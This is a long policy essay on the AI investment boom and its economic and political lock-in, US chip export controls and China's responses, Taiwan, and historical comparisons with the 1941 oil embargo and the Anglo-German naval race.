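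AI also affects growth through share prices, because people who feel richer spend more. American households' financial assets rose by $33 trillion between late 2022 and mid-2026. Knightley assumes households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which gives about $144 billion of extra spending a year, or 0.44 per cent of GDP. This probably overstates AI's effect, since it attributes the whole increase in wealth to AI.

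But some of the workers and money now going into AI would otherwise have been used elsewhere. Business investment outside AI fell year on year for six quarters in a row up to early 2026. Builders in parts of the country couldn't find enough construction workers, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. If data centre construction slowed, some of those workers could build houses and factories instead, although high interest rates have also held housing back.

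Perhaps a third of recent American growth has come from AI investment, and that growth depends on the spending continuing to rise. If the companies spent as much in 2027 as in 2026, they would still be buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment, but their contribution to growth would drop to about zero.

### Why slowing down could be politically costly

If a government wanted AI companies to build more slowly, perhaps for safety or as part of an agreement with a rival, the companies would be the first to object, because they would still owe rent on data centres they could no longer fill. Their lenders would object too, because they expect to be repaid from future AI revenue.

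Many savers would also lose money. Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple and a few other large technology companies with AI businesses make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. A pension fund that tracks the index therefore has the same share of its money in those companies, whether or not its members want to invest in AI.

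Governments may also come to rely on tax revenue from the AI boom. A county that expects years of property tax from a data centre may borrow against it to build a school, and would have to raise other taxes or cut services if the data centre never opened. National governments could lose taxes on profits and share gains. But AI may bring in less tax revenue than its growth suggests. The economists Iselin and Nunn, quoted by Conard (2026), expect it to move income from wages to capital, which the US taxes more lightly. If that shift were large enough, a government might come to depend more on AI companies than on its citizens' work for revenue.

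A slowdown would also worry officials who fear a rival. They would have to accept a higher risk of recession now in return for safety benefits that voters might never notice, and China might not slow down. Governments might be able to manage either the fear of recession or the fear of China, but the two together would make both the finance and defence ministries, which often argue over money, want AI spending to continue.

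There is some evidence that this already influences policy. The Trump administration put tariffs on a wide range of imports but largely spared the equipment that AI data centres need. However, data centres have also drawn opposition. Utilities have passed some of the cost of grid upgrades on to other customers, and Oregon responded by charging large electricity users more, according to InfoCom's *Η επενδυτική κούρσα στην AI ξεπερνά το ένα τρισ. δολάρια* (2026).

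In the midterm elections of November 2026, candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction won at both federal and state level. Share prices then fell sharply, and by 20 November the S&P 500 was more than 10 per cent below its October record, according to The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*. The elections contributed to the fall, as did investors' worries about circular financing and a leadership crisis at Nvidia. On 4 December the index was still up 6.6 per cent for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026).

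The elections are evidence against a strong version of lock-in, because voters backed limits on an industry that their savings and economy relied on. But they voted while the economy was growing fast. A better test would be whether the winners still wanted those limits after a year of recession.

### How the boom could fail

Companies may build too much even if each acts sensibly. Imagine a market that will be worth $100 billion to whichever company wins it, and suppose each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With two companies, each does best to spend $25 billion, given what the other spends. With four, each spends $18.75 billion, so the total rises from $50 billion to $75 billion even though the prize is no bigger. This happens because each company improves its own chances by reducing the others' and ignores their loss when deciding how much to spend.

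*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, builds a more realistic model of such a contest and fits it to company accounts and published deals. In the model, AI companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, and about three times as much if demand for AI responds less to lower prices. Debt and early commitments make a bust more likely. These results assume that a few companies will capture most of the market. If many companies can sell similar AI models at a profit, the pressure to overspend should be weaker.

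A bust might begin with disappointing sales. The BIS warns that lenders and investors could then withdraw and "turn the capex boom into a protracted investment bust", as American Banker reports. Companies that had counted on new loans would cancel projects. Some would have to sell their AI chips at the same time as their competitors, and because these chips have few other uses, prices would fall. That would reduce the value of the collateral behind other companies' loans and make lenders even more cautious. Circular financing could also pass customers' losses back to suppliers.

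*AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TS Lombard that AI and data centre investment would reach about 2 per cent of US GDP in 2026. If that investment halved, spending would initially fall by 1 per cent of GDP. Imports absorbed between 38 and 81 per cent of AI's contribution in the two quarters described above, so American production would fall by roughly 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of GDP. If households also lost $10 trillion in the stock market and cut their spending by 1.5 cents for each dollar lost, GDP would fall by about another 0.5 per cent.

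The total is around 1 per cent of GDP, not counting any damage to lenders or to other companies' confidence. That would be painful, and perhaps enough for a recession in a weak year, but an economy growing at 2 per cent or more could absorb it. Knightley made a similar point in November 2026, telling Reuters that a slowdown "wouldn't be a disaster" because less investment would also mean fewer imports (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October*, 2026). Exporters in Asia have more reason to worry.

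A crash alone would not cause stagnation. A recession often ends within a year or two, after which workers and capital move to other uses. Weak growth could last much longer if indebted companies spent years repaying loans instead of investing, if lenders hid their losses by continuing to lend to failing borrowers, or if governments kept paying for data centres that brought smaller and smaller benefits, as happened with Soviet investment. All three depend partly on what governments do after a crash.

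### The case for the spending

The boom's defenders can point out that its biggest spenders are among the most profitable companies in history. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had combined revenue of nearly $470 billion in one quarter of 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tech piles on $350 billion in debt* (2026), interest cost the five largest data centre builders just over $10 billion in 2025, although their debts had grown by about $350 billion in five years. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", though they expected companies to rely more on debt.

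Microsoft put its AI revenue at more than $37 billion a year, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that demand for computing power still exceeded supply. But if the four companies' planned purchases for 2026 lasted five years on average, they would have to bring in almost $150 billion a year just to cover their purchase price, before electricity, wages or profit. Purchases in 2027 would require a similar amount on top of that.

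Higher productivity could justify that cost even if some investors lost money. In experiments, AI tools have consistently made individual workers more productive. But as of July 2026, Soto and colleagues found no clear acceleration in productivity in the industries most exposed to AI. They noted that earlier technologies of this kind also took years to affect national figures, and that many companies still used AI only lightly. The lack of clear gains is therefore weak evidence that the boom is unjustified, but companies with large debts may not be able to wait for gains to appear.

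A bust could also leave something useful behind, as Britain's railway boom did in the 1840s. By the usual estimates, railway building took about 7 per cent of British GDP at its peak in 1847, more than three times the share of American GDP spent on AI in 2026. Railway shares lost over half their value, and companies never built many of the lines that Parliament had approved. Yet by 1850 Britain had roughly 6,000 miles of railway, up from about 2,000 in 1844, and trains ran on those lines for generations.

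The assets left by an AI bust would not last as long. Most of a data centre's value is in its computers, which lose value quickly because each new generation of chips offers more computing for the money. The buildings and power connections should last much longer. A bust would make existing computing power cheap for a few years, which would help universities, small companies and any government that wanted more of it.

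### Would a bust end the race?

Some companies would go bankrupt or be sold, but states would still have reasons to compete, and the surviving companies would still have trained models, engineers and data centres. A government could keep its military supplied without rescuing the whole industry, for instance by buying one failing company's data centres at a low price.

Help would probably come first from the central bank, which can cut interest rates and lend to banks in trouble. Cutting rates would have been awkward in late 2026, because US inflation was 3.8 per cent and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December. But a serious bust would bring inflation down, so this obstacle might not last.

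The government could also buy shares. According to the Congressional Research Service, US agencies have already taken stakes in or lent money to companies in sectors such as semiconductors and critical minerals, often on national security grounds, and Trump reportedly discussed government stakes in AI companies. A bill in Congress goes further and would make certain AI companies hand half their equity to a public fund that pays out to citizens. The bill is meant to share AI's profits, but it would also give every citizen a financial reason to oppose anything that made the companies less valuable, including safety rules.

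Much the same would be true of a rescue. A government that owned a large part of an AI company would lose money by restricting it, and would find it harder to let the company fail the next time. Coupling would tighten just when investors had concluded that too much had been invested in AI. Lending only to banks and other financial firms would avoid much of this, because it would protect the rest of the economy while letting AI companies go bankrupt.

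Chinese investment might be less sensitive to changes in stock market sentiment. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that, among Chinese AI companies with both government and private venture capital, 71 per cent had received government money first. American officials would worry that China might catch up or pull ahead during an American bust, and companies asking for a rescue would surely encourage that worry.

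Still, no rescue is likely to replace all the lost investment. Anthropic built its models largely for commercial customers, so the armed forces got advanced AI for a small fraction of its development cost. If private investors stopped paying, keeping investment at its 2026 pace would cost taxpayers nearly as much as the US defence budget.

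## Chip export controls and Taiwan

Much of the spending on AI goes to chips that only a few companies can make, so a government with influence over those companies can hold back a rival. The United States has used export controls to try to hold back China since October 2022. These controls may make war less likely by delaying a dangerous rival, or more likely by convincing China that its position will only get worse. Most of the factories that make these chips are in Taiwan, which China claims.

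### Why chips are a point of control

Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the leading AI chips on the open market, and Google and Amazon design others for their own data centres. All four rely on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, and for the most advanced AI chips that is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one.

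Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity depends on which chips count as advanced. The often repeated figure of 92 per cent comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, and is Taiwan's share of the world's capacity in 2019 to make logic chips with features below 10 nanometres. In 2024 the two organisations put the share at 69 per cent for 2022 and projected that it would fall to 47 per cent by 2032 as factories open elsewhere. Taiwan's share is probably higher for AI chips alone, because Nvidia and AMD rely heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC began making Nvidia chips in Arizona in 2025, but at first it had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

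The American government can block chip sales even between two foreign companies, because it claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or equipment, which every leading chipmaker uses. Chips are also practical to regulate. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that an agency can count chips, license shipments and inspect data centres, but can hardly measure what somebody intends to do with a model.

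### Four years of American controls

The first broad US rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A chip needed a licence only if both its computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips exceeded set limits, so Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the connections. In October 2023 the bureau extended the licence requirement to those chips. It also wanted to limit China's ability to make advanced chips, and in December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the December rules were meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

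In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce that rule, which left companies in Singapore and elsewhere free to buy advanced chips and rent out their computing power to Chinese customers. In April it had also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it allowed the chip again in July.

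The largest reversal came in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set in January. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test them, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff on them in transit. From December to May, the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

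Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and other business figures close to Trump wanted to keep China dependent on the United States. They had argued that China would have less reason to develop its own chips if it could buy American ones. Their opponents in Congress and the administration wanted to deny China the chips altogether because they feared what it could do with them in the meantime. Gupta and Reddie think policy swings so easily because Washington never settled which harm the controls should prevent. Without that decision, nobody has to show that relaxing the controls is safe.

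China then restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to push its companies towards domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s were left in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, but said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them.

The present American rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes:

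- Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as well as to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Most shipments to American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt.
- A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses such chips to provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or the other embargoed countries. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain one.
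- The rule formally abolishes most of the Biden administration's worldwide system.

The rule measures computing in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit of 12 million corresponds to roughly 750 chips, a small fraction of a large data centre. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. It exempts services that recommend products or posts.

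These rules may not last either. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had resigned days before their release, after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO Under Trump Pressure* reports that Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November under pressure from Trump. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist the same day. Trump has suggested that Nvidia might sell China its newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

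### China's replies

China's strongest response has been to limit mineral exports. Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. It also produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Gallium is used in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment.

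In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. On 29 September, the United States extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Ten days later, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. The controls on foreign products are similar to the American rules covering foreign chips made with American technology.

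Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls and the gallium ban for about a year. FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025) notes that the United States had promised to suspend its ownership rule in return. The April controls stayed in force, as the trade site Skillings points out, so Chinese officials could still decide which foreign manufacturers got rare earths.

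The United States and China have continued to take smaller measures against each other during the truce. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China tightened controls on drones and their parts and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list in response to restrictions on Chinese companies. In November China's foreign ministry called the new chip rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Yet a week later China kept the gallium ban on hold until 27 January 2027. The suspension of the October rare-earth controls runs until 10 January.

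Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing was showing "some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that Beijing still had many options (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). The American government has also held back. Asked about tougher chip limits before his November meeting with Xi, Trump said he did not want to insult China just before going there.

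Mutual dependence seems to have restrained both governments, at least for a year, but both are using the time to reduce that dependence. Jared Mondschein of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney thinks Trump wants stable relations until the United States can reduce its vulnerability to Beijing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese leader Xi's US visit delivers few breakthroughs* (2026). China is doing the same by leaving H200s in a warehouse. If both succeed, each will have less to lose from a confrontation.

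### Do the controls work?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Trump claimed in September that the United States led by at least a year. Both figures could be right, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and benchmarks may miss weaknesses that matter in practice. But Trump also had a political reason to claim a large lead.

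A three-month gap does not prove that controls are useless, because China has obtained so much computing power despite them. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Renting chips in foreign data centres was legal and probably more important. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast before the new rule that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy (Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI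 chips*). If so, we can learn little from good Chinese models about what China could do without American chips.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the US export control agency, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Even if it succeeded, it would make fewer chips in a year than the number of American chips Washington approved for China in six months, and the American H200 is faster than Huawei's chip.

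Chinese foundries struggle partly because they cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of such a machine but had not yet used it to make working chips. The equipment controls therefore look more effective than the chip controls, which Washington has repeatedly loosened and tightened and which Chinese companies have found ways around.

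A chip shortage may also hinder the wide use of an excellent model more than it hinders training one. A Chinese company with fewer chips could match an American model but run fewer copies of it. If national power comes to depend on how many AI agents a country can run, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, comparing only each country's best models understates the American advantage.

But the controls hardly matter for many military uses. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukrainian forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Limits on large data centres would not prevent the use of these small models or training on this dataset.

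### Taiwan as a restraint and as a target

A war over Taiwan would probably stop most production of new AI chips. American companies would not have enough chips to fill the data centres they have promised to pay for, and China would lose imported chips and much of the computing power it rents. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's output. On this view, the American and Chinese governments both have a strong reason to avoid a war over Taiwan.

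China would also gain little by capturing the factories. TSMC depends on Dutch machines and engineers, Japanese chemicals and American software, and production would soon fail without them. In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded.

China might be more tempted to destroy Taiwan's factories than to capture them. Suppose Taiwan makes 100 advanced AI chips, of which 80 go to American companies and 10 to Chinese ones, while China makes 15 of its own. American companies then add 80 chips and Chinese companies add 25. If production in Taiwan stopped, American companies would add none and Chinese companies 15. China would have fewer new chips than before, but its position relative to the United States would improve. A perfect export ban would make destroying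 the factories more tempting, because China would already be getting no chips from Taiwan and would have none to lose. American export controls therefore weaken any restraint that China's reliance on the factories provides.

The real effect would be smaller, because American companies would keep the chips they already had and could buy some from TSMC's Arizona plants, Intel or Samsung. China would risk losing its foreign trade and perhaps starting a nuclear war to slow down an opponent that was still ahead. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than AI. In September 2026 Xi urged Trump to explicitly oppose Taiwanese independence, which would have been a natural demand even if the island had no chip industry. Chips could influence when China acts, but they are unlikely to be its main reason for acting.

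TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona. As more chip production moves there, the United States will have less economic reason to defend Taiwan, so a Chinese government that wants the island may do better to wait.

The opposite danger is that Beijing decides it cannot wait. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning by the research group FP Analytics that if China believed American companies were close to AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, it might act against Taiwan before their advantage became lasting. Export controls reduce the American motive for preventive war by limiting China's future strength, but they also add to the future American strength that Beijing fears.

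### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

People who fear this second effect often point to Japan. Washington restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal to Japan in 1940. In 1941 the United States still supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil, and Japanese stocks would last around two years in peacetime or 18 months in a major war. On 26 July 1941, as Japanese troops prepared to occupy southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. He seems to have meant to allow some oil sales, but officials did not release the money to pay for them, and the freeze became a complete embargo. Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps.

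On 6 September Japan's leaders agreed to complete their preparations for war by late October if diplomacy brought no result. On 5 November they decided to attack in early December unless they had reached an agreement by then. Naval leaders argued that every month of delay used up fuel Japan could not replace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor largely to keep the American fleet from interfering while Japan seized the Dutch East Indies, which produced more oil than it needed.

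The political scientist Dale Copeland explains such decisions with a theory of trade expectations, set out most fully in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Dependence on trade encourages peace as long as a state expects trade to continue, and encourages war once it expects to be cut off. Suppose trade is worth 10 to a state, being cut off would cost it 20, and it expects a war to cost 5. If the chance that trade continues is q, peace is worth

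10q − 20(1 − q),

which is better than war only if q is above one half. If the state could replace most of what it imports, so that being cut off cost only 4, it would prefer peace even if it were certain to lose the trade.

Japan's last proposals fit this account. On 20 November it offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States restored trade and supplied oil. American officials drafted a temporary deal with limited oil sales but dropped it. On 26 November they asked Japan to withdraw from China as well as Indochina, and on 1 December Japan's leaders gave final approval for war.

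A serious objection is that the embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, which was also part of the reason Japan needed so much oil. Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937. At a conference on 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, its leaders had already decided to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Delay would have weakened Japan's position even with oil, because its leaders expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to around 30 per cent by 1944 as a result of an enormous shipbuilding programme approved by Congress.

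Copeland replies that the closing of foreign markets after 1929 helped push Japan to expand in the first place. That may be partly right, but other countries suffered from the same trade barriers without invading their neighbours. Japan was already an aggressor before the embargo, which probably determined when it attacked and made compromise much harder.

The differences between chips and oil mostly make the present situation less dangerous. A navy burns its oil, but a chip keeps working for years, so an embargo would slow the growth of China's computing power without setting a date by which its existing data centres must shut down. Japan produced very little oil, whereas China makes AI chips and has turned away American ones, which suggests that its leaders do not expect a shortage to cripple them. In Copeland's terms, they are making a cutoff less harmful. Japan could also hope to capture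 working oil fields. Its main export to the United States was silk, which gave it far less leverage than China has from rare earths. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons.

AI could be more dangerous than oil in one respect. If Chinese leaders came to believe that a small American lead would soon become permanent, they would have a reason to act before it did, even if they had plenty of chips.

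The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc is a better comparison in some ways. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies jointly limited exports of advanced technology to communist countries, and this did not lead to war between the blocs. Those countries had never depended on Western technology as Japan depended on American oil, and their governments had no reason to expect a sudden collapse. Gradual, predictable restrictions seem much safer than sudden ones, which is an argument against how Washington has managed its chip controls since 2025.

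### Is there a race to superintelligence?

Whether China sees such a deadline depends partly on what it is trying to build. Many Americans assume there is a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI as capable as people. Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because China might dominate them militarily if it pulled ahead. Raschka puts that lead at about three months.

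Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks what it would be leading in. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots, better drones or wider use of AI in its factories. A lead on benchmarks matters for war only if it gives one side an ability the other cannot counter, and if the lead lasts long enough to use.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is in this race, partly because they see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies had an interest in spreading the story because it helped them argue against regulation. Rendall and colleagues add that a government determined to win would hardly have sold its rival H200 chips.

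Chinese policy documents emphasise adoption. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030, prioritising areas such as industry, science and public services. Beijing's refusal to let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is stronger evidence of its priorities, because it was willing to give them up. A government that thought superintelligence was near, and that reaching it first would decide everything, would surely have let them in. Beijing seems to care more about a secure domestic supply of chips over the next decade.

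Chinese companies are competing at the frontier, and some of their leaders talk openly about building superintelligence. The available evidence suggests that the Chinese government is mainly pursuing AI adoption and self-reliance, though it might be hiding a larger programme or believe that rented computing is enough for now. Its priorities could also change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that if American officials keep saying there is a race, China may feel compelled to join it.

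### What the 2026 summits settled

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. The main results in May were on trade and included a joint Board of Trade. The White House also listed Chinese commitments on rare earths, but an analyst quoted by S&P Global (2026) thought the wording implied that China would keep its licensing system.

The United States and China made their clearest agreements on AI in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting planned for November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The agreements set no limits on chips, models or military uses of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to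 set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

An incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack, though Beijing might not believe it. The short published text does not define an incident or name who would answer a call. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* considered this kind of detail decisive. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

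Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Trump rejected global AI regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* noted. The two leaders planned to meet again in Florida in December, a few weeks before the pause in China's October rare-earth controls was due to end.

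## The Anglo-German naval race, 1898 to 1914

In the years before 1914, Britain was Germany's largest export market, but the two states spent sixteen years competing to build battleships and then fought each other. Germany had largely lost this race before 1914, and the competition between the armies of continental Europe did more to cause the war, though many people have taken the naval race as proof that arms races lead to war.

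### Tirpitz's plan

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Naval Office, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would make concessions rather than fight. Under the navy laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany aimed to have two large warships for every three British ones (Dirk Bönker, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, 1914-1918-online, 2015). Tirpitz thought this would be enough because even a victorious Royal Navy would lose so many ships that France or Russia could threaten it.

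The laws also made it hard for the Reichstag, the German parliament, to cut construction from one year to the next, because they fixed the size of the fleet and the age at which Germany had to replace each ship. An amendment in 1908 reduced a battleship's official life to 20 years, according to History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*. That brought replacements forward, and Germany began ordering four large ships a year instead of three.

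Tirpitz knew that Britain might attack while the German fleet was still too small to deter it. Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, suggested destroying the German fleet in harbour, but King Edward VII dismissed the idea.

For several years, Britain worried more about France and Russia than about Germany. That changed after Japan destroyed most of Russia's fleet in 1904 and 1905 and Britain settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia. Germany's naval spending was also becoming hard to overlook. *Great Britain and Germany*, a periodical article from about 1909, put it at an average of £4.6 million a year between 1889 and 1898 and £10.9 million a year over the following decade.

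### Why HMS Dreadnought partly reset the race

In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which had ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and steam turbines that drove it at 21 knots instead of 18. It made every older battleship second-rate, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this wiped out Britain's existing advantage. In 1904 Britain had 39 battleships built or under construction and Germany had 24. At the end of 1906 Britain had one dreadnought in service and Germany had none, so counting only dreadnoughts in service, Germany was behind by one ship instead of fifteen.

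HMS Dreadnought only partly reset the naval race, because Britain still had the shipyards, trained crews and tax revenue that had produced its old lead. Germany did not start building its first dreadnoughts until mid-1907. It also had to enlarge the Kiel Canal, which joins the Baltic to the North Sea, and did not finish that work until the summer of 1914. Britain could not have kept its old lead by choosing not to build Dreadnought, because the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships.

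| Date | British ships | German ships | British naval spending | German naval spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 39 | 24 | £36.8 million | £10.7 million |
| 1910 | 16 | 10 | about £40 million | about £21 million |
| 1913–14 | 45 | 26 | £48.8 million | £23.8 million |

The ship totals for 1904 cover battleships built or under construction. Those for 1910 cover dreadnoughts and battle cruisers launched by the end of the year, and are based on the yearly figures in History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914* (2025). Battle cruisers were faster than dreadnoughts but had thinner armour. For 1914, Bönker counts ships of both types in service or under construction. The spending figures for 1904 and 1913 come from Eric Dorn Brose's article on the wider arms race, also in 1914-1918-online.

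The three counts show how little Germany gained, although they are not strictly comparable. Germany had about 62 per cent as many ships as Britain in 1904. By 1914 it had more than doubled its naval spending but had only 58 per cent as many, short of the 67 per cent Tirpitz had wanted.

### The scare of 1909 and the talks of 1912

Early in 1909 British ministers suspected that Germany was secretly building warships faster than its naval laws provided. H. H. Mulliner, whose company made naval guns and wanted orders, was among those who had warned the Admiralty that the German steel firm Krupp was expanding its gun works. Ministers told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty asked for six new ships, while David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill thought four would do. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait",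 the government ordered eight. Germany had completed nine dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It had promised some contracts early but had not finished its ships any sooner.

To pay for the ships and for old-age pensions, Lloyd George raised taxes on high incomes and land. The House of Lords rejected the budget, which led to a constitutional crisis. Germany had fewer ways to raise money. Until 1913 its national government relied on taxing consumption, and according to Brose it borrowed to pay for half its new dreadnoughts.

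Both governments therefore had reason to want to spend less on the race. In 1909 Germany offered to build more slowly if Britain first promised to stay neutral in a continental war. Britain wanted the slowdown first, and it would not promise neutrality because Germany might then defeat France and Russia. Britain's war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912 but did not resolve the disagreement. The prime minister, Herbert Asquith, concluded that only a pledge of neutrality would satisfy Germany, and he called this "a promise we cannot give".

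Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because Tirpitz could block any deal and the British mainly wanted to keep their superiority for less money. On 21 May 1912 the Reichstag passed a naval bill for three more dreadnoughts, along with an army bill, according to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial*.

### Who would have lost by stopping

A shipyard that had added slipways and hired workers to build more dreadnoughts would have had to dismiss many of those workers if orders fell. Steelworks and gun makers were in the same position. Krupp earned higher profits from naval guns than from land artillery (Stevenson 2016, *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*). Governments also had a reason to keep specialist yards busy, since they might need them in a war.

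Prestige made cuts harder still. The German Navy League had more than a million members, counting affiliated organisations, and Britain had its own navy league. Crowds came to watch ship launches and fleet reviews. Political parties in both countries treated a first-rate navy as the mark of a strong nation, so anyone who proposed building fewer ships would appear to be giving in to the rival as well as putting people out of work. Bönker thinks this popular enthusiasm kept hostility alive even after Britain had won the race.

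Yet Germany did shift money away from the navy. In 1911 it sent a gunboat to Morocco to press France for concessions, but Britain backed France, and the expensive German fleet proved of little use as a threat. That winter the government gave the army priority over the navy. Shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 per cent after 1911, while army spending rose from £46.9 million that year to £78.3 million in 1913.

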